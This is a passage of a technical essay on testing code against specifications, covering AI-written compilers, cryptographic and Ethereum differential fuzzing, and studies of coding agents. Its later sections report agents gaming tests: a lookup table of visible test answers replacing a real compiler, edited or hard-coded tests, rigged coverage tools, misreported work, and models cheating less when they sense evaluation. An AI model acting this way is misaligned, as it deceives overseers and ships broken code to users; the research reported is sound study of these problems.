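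The last step is to decide which compiler, if any, is wrong. The C standard doesn't define the result of some operations, such as reading past the end of an array, so two correct compilers can treat them differently. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* lists this as one reason a disagreement may not be a compiler bug. A good generator avoids such operations. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that CLsmith, a version of Csmith for graphics-chip compilers, found more than 50 bugs with "no false alarms to explain away".

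Both programs can come from the same team. A tester can compare a compiler's optimised and unoptimised output, or run one library on two kinds of processor. Testing on different processors can matter even for formally verified code, since libcrux gave different outputs on different platforms.

YARPGen (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) calculates what each random program it generates should print, so it can test one compiler without comparing it with others. Each program and its expected output are, in effect, a new test vector.

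### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler written by 16 Claude agents working in parallel. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, a widely used human-written compiler.

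Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. He also used GCC as an oracle to locate bugs. The kernel has thousands of files, and when the finished kernel didn't work, every agent chased the same bug. Carlini therefore compiled a random majority of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If that kernel worked, the fault was in one of the files GCC had replaced. If it failed, the agents could narrow down the faulty files by compiling more of them with GCC.

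This method located faults that stopped the kernel from working, but not bugs that the kernel never triggered. Someone else then ran the compiler on random programs and posted the results on GitHub. The compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

John Regehr, whose research group built both tools, wanted to know how far the compiler was from being correct. Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen until it found a miscompilation, reduced the program to a few lines, and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix the bug and add a test for it. Codex had only the reduced program to work from and two established compilers, GCC and LLVM, to compare against. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen tests run overnight found no more bugs.

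Regehr then switched to Csmith, and another 200,000 or so tests found no failures. This result is more informative than the first because Codex had never seen a failing Csmith program. The 11 fixes must therefore have removed the causes of the earlier Csmith failures too, rather than just patching the YARPGen examples. By the rule of three, each night without a failure puts the failure rate below about one in 67,000, but only for the kind of program the tool generates.

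A later post, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026), says the compiler had contained 34 miscompilation bugs "within easy reach". It gives no breakdown, and the number matches neither the 11 fixes nor the 19 failing programs on GitHub. The 34 may include bugs found later, or Regehr may have counted differently. Eleven is the best-documented count of distinct bugs because each has a published fix, although some of those fixes include unrelated edits.

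The bugs were mostly basic. Regehr compared them to the mistakes of someone who wrote a C compiler without reading the standard carefully, and doubted that his group had ever found a similar bug in GCC. In mature compilers, random testing mostly finds bugs in the complicated code that makes programs run faster.

### Dividing by three

One of Regehr's reduced programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print the whole-number part, 1,119,164,001. Claude's compiler got this wrong. Regehr doesn't say which of the 11 fixes corrected the error, but one of them closely matches it.

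Division is slow on most processors, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. In decimal, a program could divide by 3 by multiplying by 34 and dropping the last two digits:

| Number | Times 34 | Last two digits dropped | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 680 | 6 | 6 |
| 49 | 1,666 | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 1,700 | 17 | 16 |

The shortcut works for every number up to 49. But 34 hundredths is slightly more than a third, and the excess grows with the number until, at 50, the answer is one too high.

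The usual binary version works up to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit number. Unsigned 32-bit numbers, which can't be negative, go up to 4,294,967,295. Claude's compiler wrongly treated many unsigned numbers as if they were within the signed range, so it used a shortcut meant for smaller numbers. With the usual version, Regehr's program would print 1,119,164,002.

Even above the limit, the usual shortcut fails only for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A tester checking large numbers might pick three billion and four billion, and would get the right answer both times. A random generator isn't limited to round numbers, and about one in six of the unsigned numbers it produces would expose the error.

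Cryptographic programmers use the same technique by hand. For example, the fix for the KyberSlash timing leak is correct only if its multiplication works for every number that can occur.

### Adding the comparison to the agents' own tests

Regehr thinks the compiler wouldn't have had these bugs if the agents had been able to run Csmith and YARPGen while they worked. An experiment in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this idea. Agents using a DeepSeek model wrote another C compiler from scratch in about 220,000 lines of Rust. It took 123 hours and cost $44.38 in model fees. The tests included 100 Csmith programs, with Clang, LLVM's C compiler, for comparison.

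| Result on the same 100 programs | First check | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | 93 |
| Failed to compile | 29 | 0 |
| Miscompiled | 6 | 0 |
| Too slow under both compilers | 4 | 7 |

The agents fixed all six miscompilations, and a later revision of the compiler kept all 93 passes. This is good evidence that agents can use disagreements to repair their code. The evidence that the compiler was now correct is weaker, because the later checks reused the programs that had guided the repairs, whereas Regehr's clean nights used new programs throughout.

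Running more programs from the same generator eventually stops revealing new compiler bugs. Livinskii and colleagues point out that when the generator Csmith seemed to have run out of bugs to find in GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many. Csmith had stopped finding bugs because it generates only certain kinds of program. Chopra, Li and colleagues (2026) say that both compilers still contain many undiscovered bugs after more than a decade of this testing.

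### From compilers to security code

Like a cryptographic library, a compiler follows a long, detailed specification, can silently produce wrong output, and has older implementations to compare it with. Code that an agent writes for either one can pass a respected test suite and still have basic bugs, as Claude's compiler did.

Cryptographic libraries written in C also depend on a compiler. The documentation for Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler* lists libsodium and mbedTLS, two widely used cryptographic libraries, among the projects that compile and pass their own test suites. Some of the 11 bugs Regehr found were probably present when those suites passed. The documentation's one human-written paragraph advises against using the compiler because nobody has validated its correctness.

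Cryptographic programs are in some respects easier to compare than C compilers. Once a tester fixes the random inputs, two correct ML-KEM programs must produce identical bytes, so a single differing byte shows that at least one program is wrong. Correct compilers can produce quite different instructions, so a tester has to run the compiled programs to compare them.

The comparison with compilers overstates how well random inputs expose rare errors, though. Claude's compiler failed on 14% of random Csmith programs, while OpenSSL's carry error affected at most one random input in 2^64. Running random tests overnight would have found the compiler's bugs hundreds of times but almost certainly missed OpenSSL's, unless the generator favoured edge cases.

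Comparing implementations also reveals little about whether code rejects bad input. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, tried Claude's compiler and found that it handled correct programs well but did "very poorly" at detecting programs that break the rules of C. Jones suggests that this is because the model learned from public C code, most of which contains no such errors. Csmith and YARPGen generate only valid programs, so all 400,000 of Regehr's clean tests could have passed even if the compiler accepted every invalid program.

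Random ML-KEM tests won't catch a missing modulus check if they never include an invalid key, and running the same tests on a second implementation doesn't help. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) points to a free collection of tests that the agents could have used, covering 80 sections of the C standard that set out rules about invalid code.

Regehr doubts that using AI-written code where security is critical will be a good idea in the near future. He argues that fuzzers are powerful but may miss flaws such as an application misusing a cryptographic library. Comparing implementations can also miss these flaws, because two applications that misuse a library in the same way give the same output.

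### Forty-eight signature checkers

Comparing real security code has to include inputs that programs should reject. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, Kozyreva and Hoque (2026) tested 48 implementations of signature checking for PKCS#1 v1.5, a long-established format for RSA signatures.

To check a signature, the program raises it to a publicly known power, keeping the remainder after division by a large number in the public key. The result should be a block of bytes exactly as long as that number, with this layout:

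| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Start | The bytes 00 and 01 |
| Padding | At least eight bytes, all FF |
| Separator | The byte 00 |
| Hash information | The name of the hash function, then the message's hash |

Programs that check this layout loosely can accept forgeries. If the public power is 3, checking a signature means cubing it. Only the owner of the private key can find a signature whose cube gives one exact block. But if the program ignores extra bytes at the end, an attacker only needs a number whose cube begins correctly, which is easy to find. For example, if the block has to begin with 1234, the attacker can use 10,727, whose cube is 1,234,340,110,583.

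Kozyreva and Hoque wrote the layout as a set of formal rules, and a program altered those rules in 1,500 ways. Some alterations deleted a part of the block, and others swapped two parts or added a stray byte at the end. For each altered set, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a script to generate 20 blocks, for a total of about 30,000 test cases.

The oracle was Morpheus, an earlier tool with a formally verified checker for this format. If a library accepted a block that Morpheus rejected, the library had violated the standard. Because this test doesn't rely on a vote among the 48 implementations, it would work even if all 48 made the same mistake.

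Earlier tests with Morpheus had found 13 categories of violation in these libraries, apart from simple incompatibilities. The new tests reproduced 10 of them, including all five that could allow forged signatures. They also found a new violation in LibTomCrypt, which accepted a block without the 00 byte at the start. CryptX accepted the block too, because it uses LibTomCrypt for its cryptography. All the other libraries rejected it. LibTomCrypt and CryptX counted as separate implementations, but comparing only those two would not have revealed the violation.

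The three missed categories were minor, and the researchers attributed the misses to the scripts. GPT-5-nano's scripts nearly always ran, but only 17.5% followed the altered rules faithfully. Many got the padding length wrong, and a few ignored the alteration and produced valid blocks. The 17.5% figure is slightly unfair to the model, because 29% of the scripts had to work from rules that contradicted each other, but excluding those scripts raises the faithful share only to about a quarter. A larger model would probably do better, but a tester who checked only that the scripts ran and produced varied blocks would not have known that most of them were testing the wrong thing.

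The most recent versions of OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS in the study had only one kind of problem. The hash information can include an empty field, and the standard requires programs to accept a signature with or without it. All three libraries rejected signatures without it. This error doesn't help a forger, but comparing only those three libraries would not have revealed it, because they all gave the same wrong answer.

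### No client is right by definition

The most ambitious use of differential testing for security may be in Ethereum, a blockchain that many computers maintain together. These computers run different programs, called clients, written by independent teams from the same specification. If a bug stops one client, the others can keep the network running. But if two clients disagree about which transactions are valid, the network can split into groups with conflicting records.

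The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, doesn't treat any client as correct by definition. In the talk *Trust No Single Witness*, Shastry, a security engineer at the foundation, argues that Ethereum has no ground truth. A computer can run one version of the central rules, but that version is incomplete and can contain mistakes, so Shastry treats it as one more source of evidence.

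Each night, the Foundation's fuzzer generates transactions and runs them on about 80 copies of the clients at once. It checks whether the clients agree on two hashes, one of the resulting records and one of the steps that led to them. A standard file format lets an engineer replay any disagreement on every client within milliseconds, so most of the remaining work is deciding which client broke the rules.

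On 17 July 2025, one team added elliptic-curve code to its client. Both coordinates of a point on the curve must be smaller than a fixed number. The new code should have rejected coordinates that were too large, but it silently reduced them. About 12 hours later, the fuzzer found a point that this client accepted and another client, geth, rejected. The team merged a fix two days later, before the code reached any release.

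This is almost the same mistake as a missing modulus check in ML-KEM. Here, comparing implementations revealed the mistake within a day because the fuzzer generated points with oversized coordinates and geth checked for them.

Shastry lists three kinds of bug that the fuzzer can't detect: shared misreadings of the specification, attacks on the network connections between clients, and many errors in checking whole blocks of transactions, for which there is no standard format to replay. About half of the genuine bugs that outsiders recently reported for a reward were in networking, and almost none were in the part that the fuzzer covers. That is a good sign for the fuzzer, which may well have found most of the bugs in that part first, but it also shows that many bugs fall outside the comparison.

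### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Aviation engineers had hoped to rely on separate teams making different mistakes, but Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible amount of testing could establish that they do for ultra-reliable software. For ordinary programs, an experiment can show that the assumption is false. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran a million random tests on each program.

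Each program was very reliable on its own, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests, far more often than if their failures had been independent.

Supporters of multi-version software, notably Algirdas Avižienis at UCLA, objected that the students had not followed the disciplined development process the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and never claimed that extra versions were useless. A second version still catches every mistake in the first that it does not share, but multiplying the two failure rates does not reliably estimate how often both versions will fail together.

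Implementations can share failures because the specification is ambiguous, or because some parts of the problem are hard for everyone and careful people make mistakes in the same places even when the text is clear. The reason was simpler for the BLAKE hash function, because every implementation submitted to the competition came from the same designers.

In *SPECA*, Kamba and Sannai (2026) looked for shared mistakes in 11 Ethereum clients during a public contest to find bugs in an upcoming upgrade. Their system used a language model to turn the specification into a checklist of requirements and look for the code that implemented each one. When one client failed an item, the system checked the same item in the others. In one case, a client did not check that a number was within its allowed range, and neither did two others.

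The contest's judges accepted 17 of Kamba and Sannai's 54 reports, and 13 of the 17 came from taking a finding in one client and looking for it in the rest. That fits the idea that teams reading the same text make the same mistakes, but it doesn't show how common shared mistakes are, because the system went looking for them. Sixteen of the 17 were in the contest's lowest category, for improvements with no direct effect on security, and the system missed all seven of the contest's high- and medium-severity bugs.

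Two clients can also have the same bug because they share code. One of the high-severity bugs was in a cryptographic library outside the clients. Clients that rely on the same library will get the same results from it whether it is right or wrong, just as CryptX's results matched LibTomCrypt's.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Until recently, a second implementation was expensive, and many specifications had only one good implementation. If an agent can write a compiler for $44, a developer can afford several implementations of almost any standard and compare them. The value of the comparison depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

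Kamba and Sannai suspect that AI tools are making shared mistakes more common, and they offer this as a possible explanation for their results. If several teams use the same few models, those models could put the same bug into every team's code. Kamba and Sannai didn't examine which parts of the clients AI had written, so this explanation is still a guess.

There is better evidence about repeated attempts by one model. Researchers gave 16 language models programming problems from two standard sets, had each model write several programs per problem, and compared the programs' outputs. Disagreement among a model's programs revealed about two-thirds of the problems on which it made errors, while on the rest its programs agreed and were wrong.

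Those were short exercises, and the proportion could be quite different for something like FIPS 203. But if a third of the errors are shared, comparison can find at most the other two-thirds. Testing more inputs eventually exposes rare errors that aren't shared, but it doesn't raise that limit.

Using models from different companies ought to help, but it is hard to say how much because the models learn from much of the same public code and read the same specifications. Both AI-written compilers miscompiled Csmith programs, but neither Regehr nor Huang and colleagues checked whether they failed for the same reasons. Codex's repairs to Claude's compiler show that one company's model can fix another's mistakes once a test has revealed them, but not whether Codex would have avoided those mistakes in the first place.

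The best implementation to compare against is probably one that people wrote before coding agents existed, because they can't have picked up a model's habits. But the agent may have learned from that implementation. Regehr notes that the models' training data includes many C compilers. Similarly, an agent that has learned from the reference code for a cryptographic standard may reproduce its bugs. Kyber's reference code leaves out the modulus check, so an agent that copied its structure would leave it out too, and the two programs would agree on every key the check should reject.

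To catch mistakes that several clients share, the Ethereum Foundation uses a language model to turn the specification's text into properties that a program can check, such as a rule that clients must reject oversized coordinates. A client that breaks the rule fails the test even if all the others break it too. But the model that writes the property and the agent that writes the code both work from the same sentence, and if they misinterpret it in the same way, the test will pass.

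## Do coding agents write to the tests or to the specification?

A passing suite is much weaker evidence if the agent has already run it 50 times and changed the code after every failure. Human programmers work this way too, but an agent can get through hundreds of rounds overnight with nobody watching.

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 5% of inputs. It has about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests (0.95^100), so a pass would be good evidence that the program is better than that. Now suppose an agent writes 200 versions with the same error rate but different errors, and keeps any version that passes. The chance that at least one passes is about 70%, even though the agent did nothing dishonest. If the agent instead reads each failed test and adds a line of code for that input, the program will always end up passing all 100 tests, but it will still be wrong on about 5% of all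 other inputs.

The rule of three gives no valid bound here either, because the agent kept changing the code until that particular suite passed.

### Thirty programs, two sets of tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far visible tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work. They gave agents 30 programs to write, ranging in size from a reader for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The researchers' reference version of the JSON reader is about 1,500 lines long, and the kernel is about 110,000. One of the programs was a library of basic cryptographic functions.

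Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times. There are 59 of them on average, and each checks a single feature. The held-out set averages 93 tests, which combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A held-out test would join two tables, group the result by a column from the join, and filter the groups. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets.

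The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but weaker models did much worse than stronger ones on the held-out tests, so a developer who saw only the visible scores could not have told a good program from a bad one.

The gap also grew with the size of the task, measured in lines of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000, where at least one program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

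Size is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task, though, because it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some of the large tasks also have few held-out tests. One database task has 11, so each test moves the score by nine points, and a single missing feature that all 11 needed would produce a huge gap. An implementation of ML-KEM alone usually takes a few thousand lines at most, so it falls at the safer end of the range. A general-purpose library such as OpenSSL is larger than anything in the benchmark.

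### A compiler that could not compile

More work did not close these gaps, which suggests that they did not come from unfinished work. In SpecBench, an outer program calls the agent repeatedly, and each call produces a new version of the code. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which version to improve next. With all three, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as it went on.

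In one run on the C compiler task, the agent first wrote a real compiler that handled about half the tests. It later replaced the compiler with a long table that matched each visible test program to its correct output. The agent had obtained these outputs by running the tests through an existing compiler.

| Version | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
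| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| Table of answers | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |

An agent came up with the table, which was a cheat. The outer program simply picked the version with the highest visible score, so it kept the table and discarded the legitimate version.

In an earlier study, the same team had agents speed up routines for graphics chips. The agents could measure the speed of each routine on its own, while the researchers also measured how fast a whole AI model trained with it. After 10 steps, 26% of cases showed a faster routine but no faster training, and after 100 steps, 58% did. The team counted all of these as reward hacking. However, a real speedup can make no difference to training speed if the routine accounts for little of the training time.

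### Cheating or honest failure

SpecBench has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as reward hacking, reasoning that a program that follows the specification would pass both sets of tests. A gap shows that the program doesn't follow the specification, but not why. An agent that honestly gets every feature working but fails to make them work together produces the same gap as one that cheats. A gap of zero can also be misleading, since a program that fails every test has no gap. On the compiler task, the gaps of zero came from programs that didn't work.

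The paper's evidence mostly points to honest failure rather than deliberate exploitation of the tests. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, features that didn't work together, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits, which were rare. A more typical failure was a database that passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining and for grouping, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

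The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. This should have shrunk the gap if the agents had the skill and lacked only a reason to use it. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because the combinations were hard to get right. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also fits this explanation, because they are more likely to be less skilled than to be more prone to gaming the tests.

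Part of the gap comes from differences between the two sets of tests. Claude's C compiler, which nobody had tuned to SpecBench, had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Of the 299 held-out tests for that task, 61 check that the compiler rejects such programs, while the visible tests cover ordinary features of the language. An agent could lose 20 points on those 61 tests without trying to game the tests.

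I would therefore read the gap as a good measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's correctness, but a poor measure of cheating. A large gap is still a reason to inspect a run more closely. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, but the gap was much larger in runs that a judge had labelled as reward hacking. The judge was a language model with access to the held-out scores, so some of the agreement between its labels and the gap is built in.

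A flaw that leaks someone's data does the same harm whether the agent cheated or failed honestly. The difference matters more for deciding how to respond. A more capable model should fail honestly less often, but it may be at least as good at finding shortcuts.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Another way to measure cheating is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, an extra test contradicts a correct one, so no ordinary program can pass both tests.

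The agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would score zero. On tasks built from SWE-bench, which uses real codebases, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required.

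These figures, including GPT-5's 76% cheating rate, don't apply to ordinary work, where most tests are correct and an honest solution exists. Some of the apparent cheating may have been confusion. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a wrong test, saying it was preserving compatibility with older behaviour, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. Following the tests isn't always a bad habit, since in real projects they are sometimes more up to date than the written description, but here the instructions were clear about which to follow.

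ImpossibleBench also measured the effect of repeated attempts. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average success rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the short conflicting problems, but a similar change on the real codebases only cut it from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human worked better on the codebases. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. At least for the OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have come from having to keep submitting with no other way to finish.

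### Which way the rate is moving

Those models date from 2025. Within one company's range, the rate of overt cheating has since gone down. Zhong and colleagues had already found that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems:

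| Model | No special instructions | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

The newest cheating rates are lower still, but harder to trust. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) ran Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on an unfinished benchmark of environments with tempting shortcuts. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and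 the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

If Fable 5.2 behaves better when it believes it is being tested, its average on a benchmark is less useful for predicting what it does at work. On a separate task that had a weak grader but didn't look like a trap, it still exploited the grader's weakness. In some runs it also misreported what its code did. The post describes a couple of days' work on a few environments, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

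Anthropic's audit of the related Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Other measurements show models getting better at a different shortcut, looking up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis published by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful solutions on a version of SWE-bench. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every copy of the answer from the agents' environment, and nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest tasks. Copying a correct fix ruins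 a benchmark, but it may suit a user who only wants working code. With cryptography, the agent also copies any bugs in the original.

How much agents cheat also depends on the opportunities they get. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which follows agents through AI research tasks, found cheating in most runs on one task and in none on another, which used problems from a mathematics competition. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, cheated 1.6 times per run, and the GPT models 0.3 times or less. When GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, cheated, they nearly always used the same method. The agent read which test items the model it was training had failed, wrote training examples to cover them, and ran the test again. This closely resembles adding a line of code for every failed test.

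Blatant cheating by the newest Claude models is probably becoming less common, but nobody has run the same test on several generations of models from every major company. An agent working on a real library may also cheat at a different rate than it does on a benchmark.

### Tests the agent has not seen

Hiding the tests works well against the crudest cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid all of them, the pass rate on impossible tasks dropped to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on the original tasks. It reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests, but did nothing to stop an agent from tailoring its code to a specific test.

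A sensible compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others, as SpecBench does. The held-out tests lose their value if someone reports the failures to the agent and asks for a repair, because the agent can then write to those tests too. A team that repeats this ten times needs ten fresh sets, or at least one saved for the end.

Public test vectors are hard to use as held-out tests. Wycheproof and the official examples for many standards have been online for years, so a model may have learned them in training even if the developer keeps the files away from the agent. Held-out tests for a new cryptographic library would therefore have to be new.

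Held-out tests should also differ in kind from the visible ones. A second batch of valid ML-KEM keys, for example, would also fail to reveal a missing modulus check, so the two scores would match. SpecBench's held-out tests are informative because they exercise behavior that the visible tests don't. Even then, a held-out set is finite, and Zhao and colleagues caution that a small gap between the scores doesn't prove a program correct.

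Generated tests prevent memorisation more thoroughly, because a fuzzer can produce new inputs on every run, which makes a table of old answers useless. If the outer program in the compiler run had scored each version on freshly generated C programs, the 2,900-line table would have scored close to zero and the genuine compiler would have easily beaten it. This is why Regehr considers a program generator much stronger than a fixed suite. The agent can still neglect anything the generator never produces.

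Another approach is to ask the agent to check itself, but in the study of graphics-chip routines the results were too erratic for a developer to rely on much. Zhao and colleagues sometimes had the agent review its own history for signs of reward hacking. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but with a 10% or 20% chance it didn't improve. On a second set of tasks, the rate rose from 44% to 65% with one version of the review.

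### Oracles that pull in opposite directions

Regehr proposes giving the agent so many automatic checks, which he calls executable oracles, that it has no room left to do the job badly. But an agent may game each check. Regehr has seen agents leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig the tool that measures test coverage, and hard-code specific test cases into the program. He suggests pairing checks, where possible, so that the easy way to satisfy one fails the other.

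His example comes from compilers, which can sometimes work out part of a number before the program runs. For instance, the last binary digit of an even number is always 0. LLVM tracks these known digits, and for each operation it needs a small function that works out which digits of the result are certain.

The operation AND, for example, gives a 1 only where both inputs have a 1. Suppose the compiler has computed that the first number has the form 10?? and the second ?1?0, where a question mark is an unknown digit. The second digit of the result must be 0 because the first number has a 0 there, and the last digit must be 0 because the second number ends in 0. The other two digits could be 0 or 1, so the best possible answer is ?0?0.

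A function is sound if every digit it marks as known is certain to have that value, and precise if it marks as many digits as it can. Unsound functions lead to miscompiled programs, while imprecise ones only make programs slower.

| Function's answer | Digits claimed | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| ???? | 0 | yes |
| 0000 | 4 | no, since 1000 AND 1100 is 1000 |
| ?0?0 | 2 | yes |

An agent rewarded only for soundness could always answer ????, which is never wrong but useless, while one rewarded only for precision could always claim all four digits. To do well on both, an agent has to work out the real answer. Regehr gave Codex one tool that verified soundness and another that measured precision, and Codex wrote functions better than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his group's earlier research. He set no limit on length, and some functions became very long. A cap on code size would be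 easy to add as a third check.

A test suite for security code needs both inputs the code should accept and inputs it should reject. A door lock tested only with wrong codes can pass by rejecting every entry, and one tested only with right codes can pass by accepting every entry. Less obviously, an agent rewarded for making decapsulation faster could introduce a timing leak like KyberSlash, unless a second tool flags operations whose duration depends on secret data.

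Pairing two checks doesn't help much if both are fixed lists of cases, because an agent can memorise two lists as easily as one. Regehr's example worked partly because one of the tools verified soundness instead of sampling a few cases. Few properties of a cryptographic library are that easy to check automatically.

Regehr argues that if an important quality of a program has no automatic check, nobody should expect an agent to get it right reliably. He counts security among these qualities, along with maintainability and readability, so he warns against using AI-written code where security is critical.

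He wrote that in March 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since, but this doesn't fully answer the argument, which is mostly about what developers can measure. The argument is probably too broad for security as a whole, since a test that supplies a bad key can detect a missing modulus check. It is much harder to rebut for flaws like an application's misuse of a sound library, because no existing tool reliably gives the agent a failing result for them.

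## What flaws have been found in AI-written security code?

Regehr's warning is an argument rather than a record of failures. There is little direct evidence of what goes wrong, and it comes from a few projects whose developers disclosed that AI wrote most of the code and from laboratory studies in which models wrote short programs.

### Two missing checks at Cloudflare

In March 2025, Cloudflare was developing a new library for OAuth, a standard that lets one application use someone's account on another service without learning the password. Claude wrote most of the code. Cloudflare says security experts reviewed every line against the relevant standards, so the library was not "vibe coded", a term for accepting AI-written code without much scrutiny. Kenton Varda, the engineer behind the library, had expected to laugh at Claude's work and was shocked by how good it looked.

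Suppose a calendar app needs to read a user's email. The app sends the user's browser to the email service, along with a return address. Once the user approves, the service sends the browser to that address with a short-lived code. The app then exchanges the code for an access token, which lets it read the email.

The service has to compare the return address with a list that the app registered in advance. Otherwise an attacker can make a link that names the calendar app but gives the attacker's own address, and the service will send the code there. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that Cloudflare's library checked the address only when someone traded in the code, after the service had already sent it. The attack worked only if the victim had approved the app before and the service approved repeat requests automatically, as many do.

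The rule is one of the best known in OAuth. In the same entry, the library's author admits to knowing the rule and thinking about it a lot during the design, but forgetting to make sure the check was in the code.

Miggo's *CVE-2025-4143*, an entry in a security company's database, reports that the fix came with a new test that sends an unregistered return address and checks that it is rejected. The earlier tests presumably had no such case, since the flawed library would have failed it. Legitimate apps send only registered addresses, so tests modelled on them pass despite the flaw. ML-KEM's modulus check is easy to miss for the same reason.

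The second flaw was in PKCE, a protection against stolen codes. The app generates a random secret and sends a hash of it with the first request. It reveals the secret only when it redeems the code, so a thief who has only the code can't use it. OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025) reports that a downgrade attack could make the library skip the PKCE check. In a typical PKCE downgrade, the attacker leaves out the hash, and the service treats the request as coming from an older app that doesn't use PKCE. The library implements the draft of OAuth 2.1, which requires PKCE.

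A test with the right secret and a test with a wrong one could both have passed. To find a downgrade, a tester has to leave out something a normal app always sends.

The database entry rates the PKCE flaw 5.3 out of 10 (medium). stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* lists the same flaw at 9.8 (critical), so a count of "critical" flaws in AI-written code could depend heavily on the source of the scores. Cloudflare had fixed both flaws by the start of May 2025, and stack.watch listed no others as of June 2026.

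### What the reviewers caught

Cloudflare published the prompts alongside the code, so anyone can see where people corrected Claude. The library encrypts some of the data it stores, and only someone with a valid token is supposed to be able to decrypt it. A leaked database would then reveal very little.

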